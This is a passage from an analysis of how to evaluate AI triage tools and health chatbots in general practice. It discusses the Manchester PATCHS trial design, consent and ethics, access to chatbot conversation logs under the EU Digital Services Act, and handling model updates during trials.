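Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage. Nineteen used data from emergency departments or hospitals, and the other three studied primary care through written cases or interviews. None used data from real patients in everyday general practice.

A University of Manchester trial should fill part of that gap. About 1,000 English practices use PATCHS, an online form for patients to request help. Its optional AI flags urgent and emergency requests for staff and tells the patient what to do, such as going to an emergency department. *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024) describes a plan to give the AI to 20 practices and compare them with 20 others, using data from the 12 months before and after. The comparison practices are essential for separating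 the AI's effect from the general growth in online requests, which tripled in England from 2.7 million a month in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025.

The main outcome is the share of urgent requests that staff take more than 48 hours to complete, or 24 hours for emergencies. Brown and colleagues expected this to be about 25% and hoped to detect a fall to 20%. In their simulations with 20 practices in each group, the chance of detecting that fall was 100% if practices didn't differ, 72% if they differed slightly and 21% at the largest variation they tried.

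The researchers will also count appointments, emergency department visits and emergency admissions across the practices' whole populations, and estimate their cost. This comes closer to measuring net demand than most studies do. But they decided not to measure patients' health, partly because patients come with so many different problems, so the trial can't estimate the net effect on welfare. Everyone in the trial has also already asked their practice for help.

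Two choices in the analysis could affect the results. Some patients withdraw their request after the AI tells them to go elsewhere, and the main analysis assumes that they all found care without delay. Whether patients do find care elsewhere is a large part of what researchers studying substitution want to know. Control practices can also ask for the AI, and the main analysis then moves them to the AI group if they have enough follow-up data. Practices that ask may already be trying hardest to reduce delays, so moving them undoes some of the benefit of randomising. The plan includes checks that exclude the patients who withdrew and keep each practice in its original group, and those results are worth reading first.

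The public register lists no results from the trial. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024) lists the study as ongoing, with a completion date of 30 April 2026, but the entry was last edited in November 2024, so the status may be out of date.

The second study is a rapid evaluation funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which also funds the Manchester trial. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in July in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, and they expect to finish by the end of January 2027. The team, from the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, is interviewing patients, staff and suppliers, holding workshops and reviewing the literature. They will examine how practices use AI triage and how it could fit with the NHS App, but they won't estimate its effect on visits or health. The most useful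 result for later researchers may be a framework for evaluating and monitoring such tools, which the team plans to base on a review of gaps in current evaluations.

### Withholding advice and encouraging it

Members of the control group in the proposed trial keep every source of advice they had. Assigning the chatbot at random is fair as long as nobody knows whether it does more good than harm.

Encouraging people to use the chatbot is harder to justify, because the researchers are steering people with real symptoms towards advice that may be wrong. They will probably have to screen out anyone with signs of an emergency and tell them to call an ambulance, but this protects both groups from the errors that the study needs to count, so the trial would make the chatbot look safer than it is. The practice-level records would still include emergencies among people who never answered the weekly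 message. An independent committee should check deaths and severe delays during the trial, though with harm this rare it may have too few cases to act on.

The trial may also lengthen or shorten waits for patients of the same practice who never joined. Researchers can't ask each of them for consent, so they would need the agreement of the practices and an ethics committee. In the Manchester trial, the company that makes PATCHS contacts only the practices chosen to get the AI, to spare the others disappointment. Patients can opt out of sharing their data at any time. These arrangements are reasonable for a tool already on sale that helps staff sort forms, but people whom researchers are nudging towards a chatbot should know that they are in an experiment.

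### Getting the logs

Researchers need to know who used a chatbot, when, and what it told them. In Sichuan, a start-up supplied the chatbot, and the hospital could link all but 42 of the 998 conversations to a patient. ChatGPT's logs belong to OpenAI. Because early users had most of their health conversations outside ChatGPT's dedicated health space, a full record would have to include their ordinary chats, which also cover their work, marriages and money.

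With participants' permission, software run by the company could pick out their health conversations and pass only those to a secure research database. Independent researchers would have to check a sample for health conversations it missed. Participants could instead download and share their own histories, but they may have deleted the chats that matter. Browsing data of the kind Shi and colleagues used doesn't require the company's help, but it shows only that someone opened ChatGPT, not what they asked.

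The EU's Digital Services Act may help, because it lets approved researchers request data from very large online search engines to study serious risks, including risks to public health. Shi and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines in August 2026. It is unclear whether researchers could request data on conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

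A company that supplies the logs should have no say in the analysis. The Manchester trial is a fairly good example of this. University researchers analyse anonymised data that the company provides, and they don't know which practices had the AI until they have finished.

### Models that change during the trial

The chatbot's developer will probably replace the model during a year-long trial. Researchers could ask the developer to keep one version running for participants. This would isolate the effect of that version, but nobody else would be using it by the time the results appeared. Researchers could instead let the model change as it does for everyone and treat the trial as a test of the chatbot service. This is more useful to a health service, provided that the researchers record which version answered each question.

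Researchers should also give the chatbot the same set of written cases every week. If it starts recommending hospital for more of the mild headache cases, they will know when its advice changed and can compare visits before and after. That comparison would be much stronger if a random half of users received the new version first.

A second Manchester study of PATCHS shows another way to handle model updates. According to Veeva's *improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*, the team will run new models in the background on real requests, without showing the results to staff or patients. The team will then replace the live models with the best new ones and measure how often staff and patients agree with them. The background stage tests models on real patients' requests before they can mislead anyone, but it can't show how patients would have acted on the advice.
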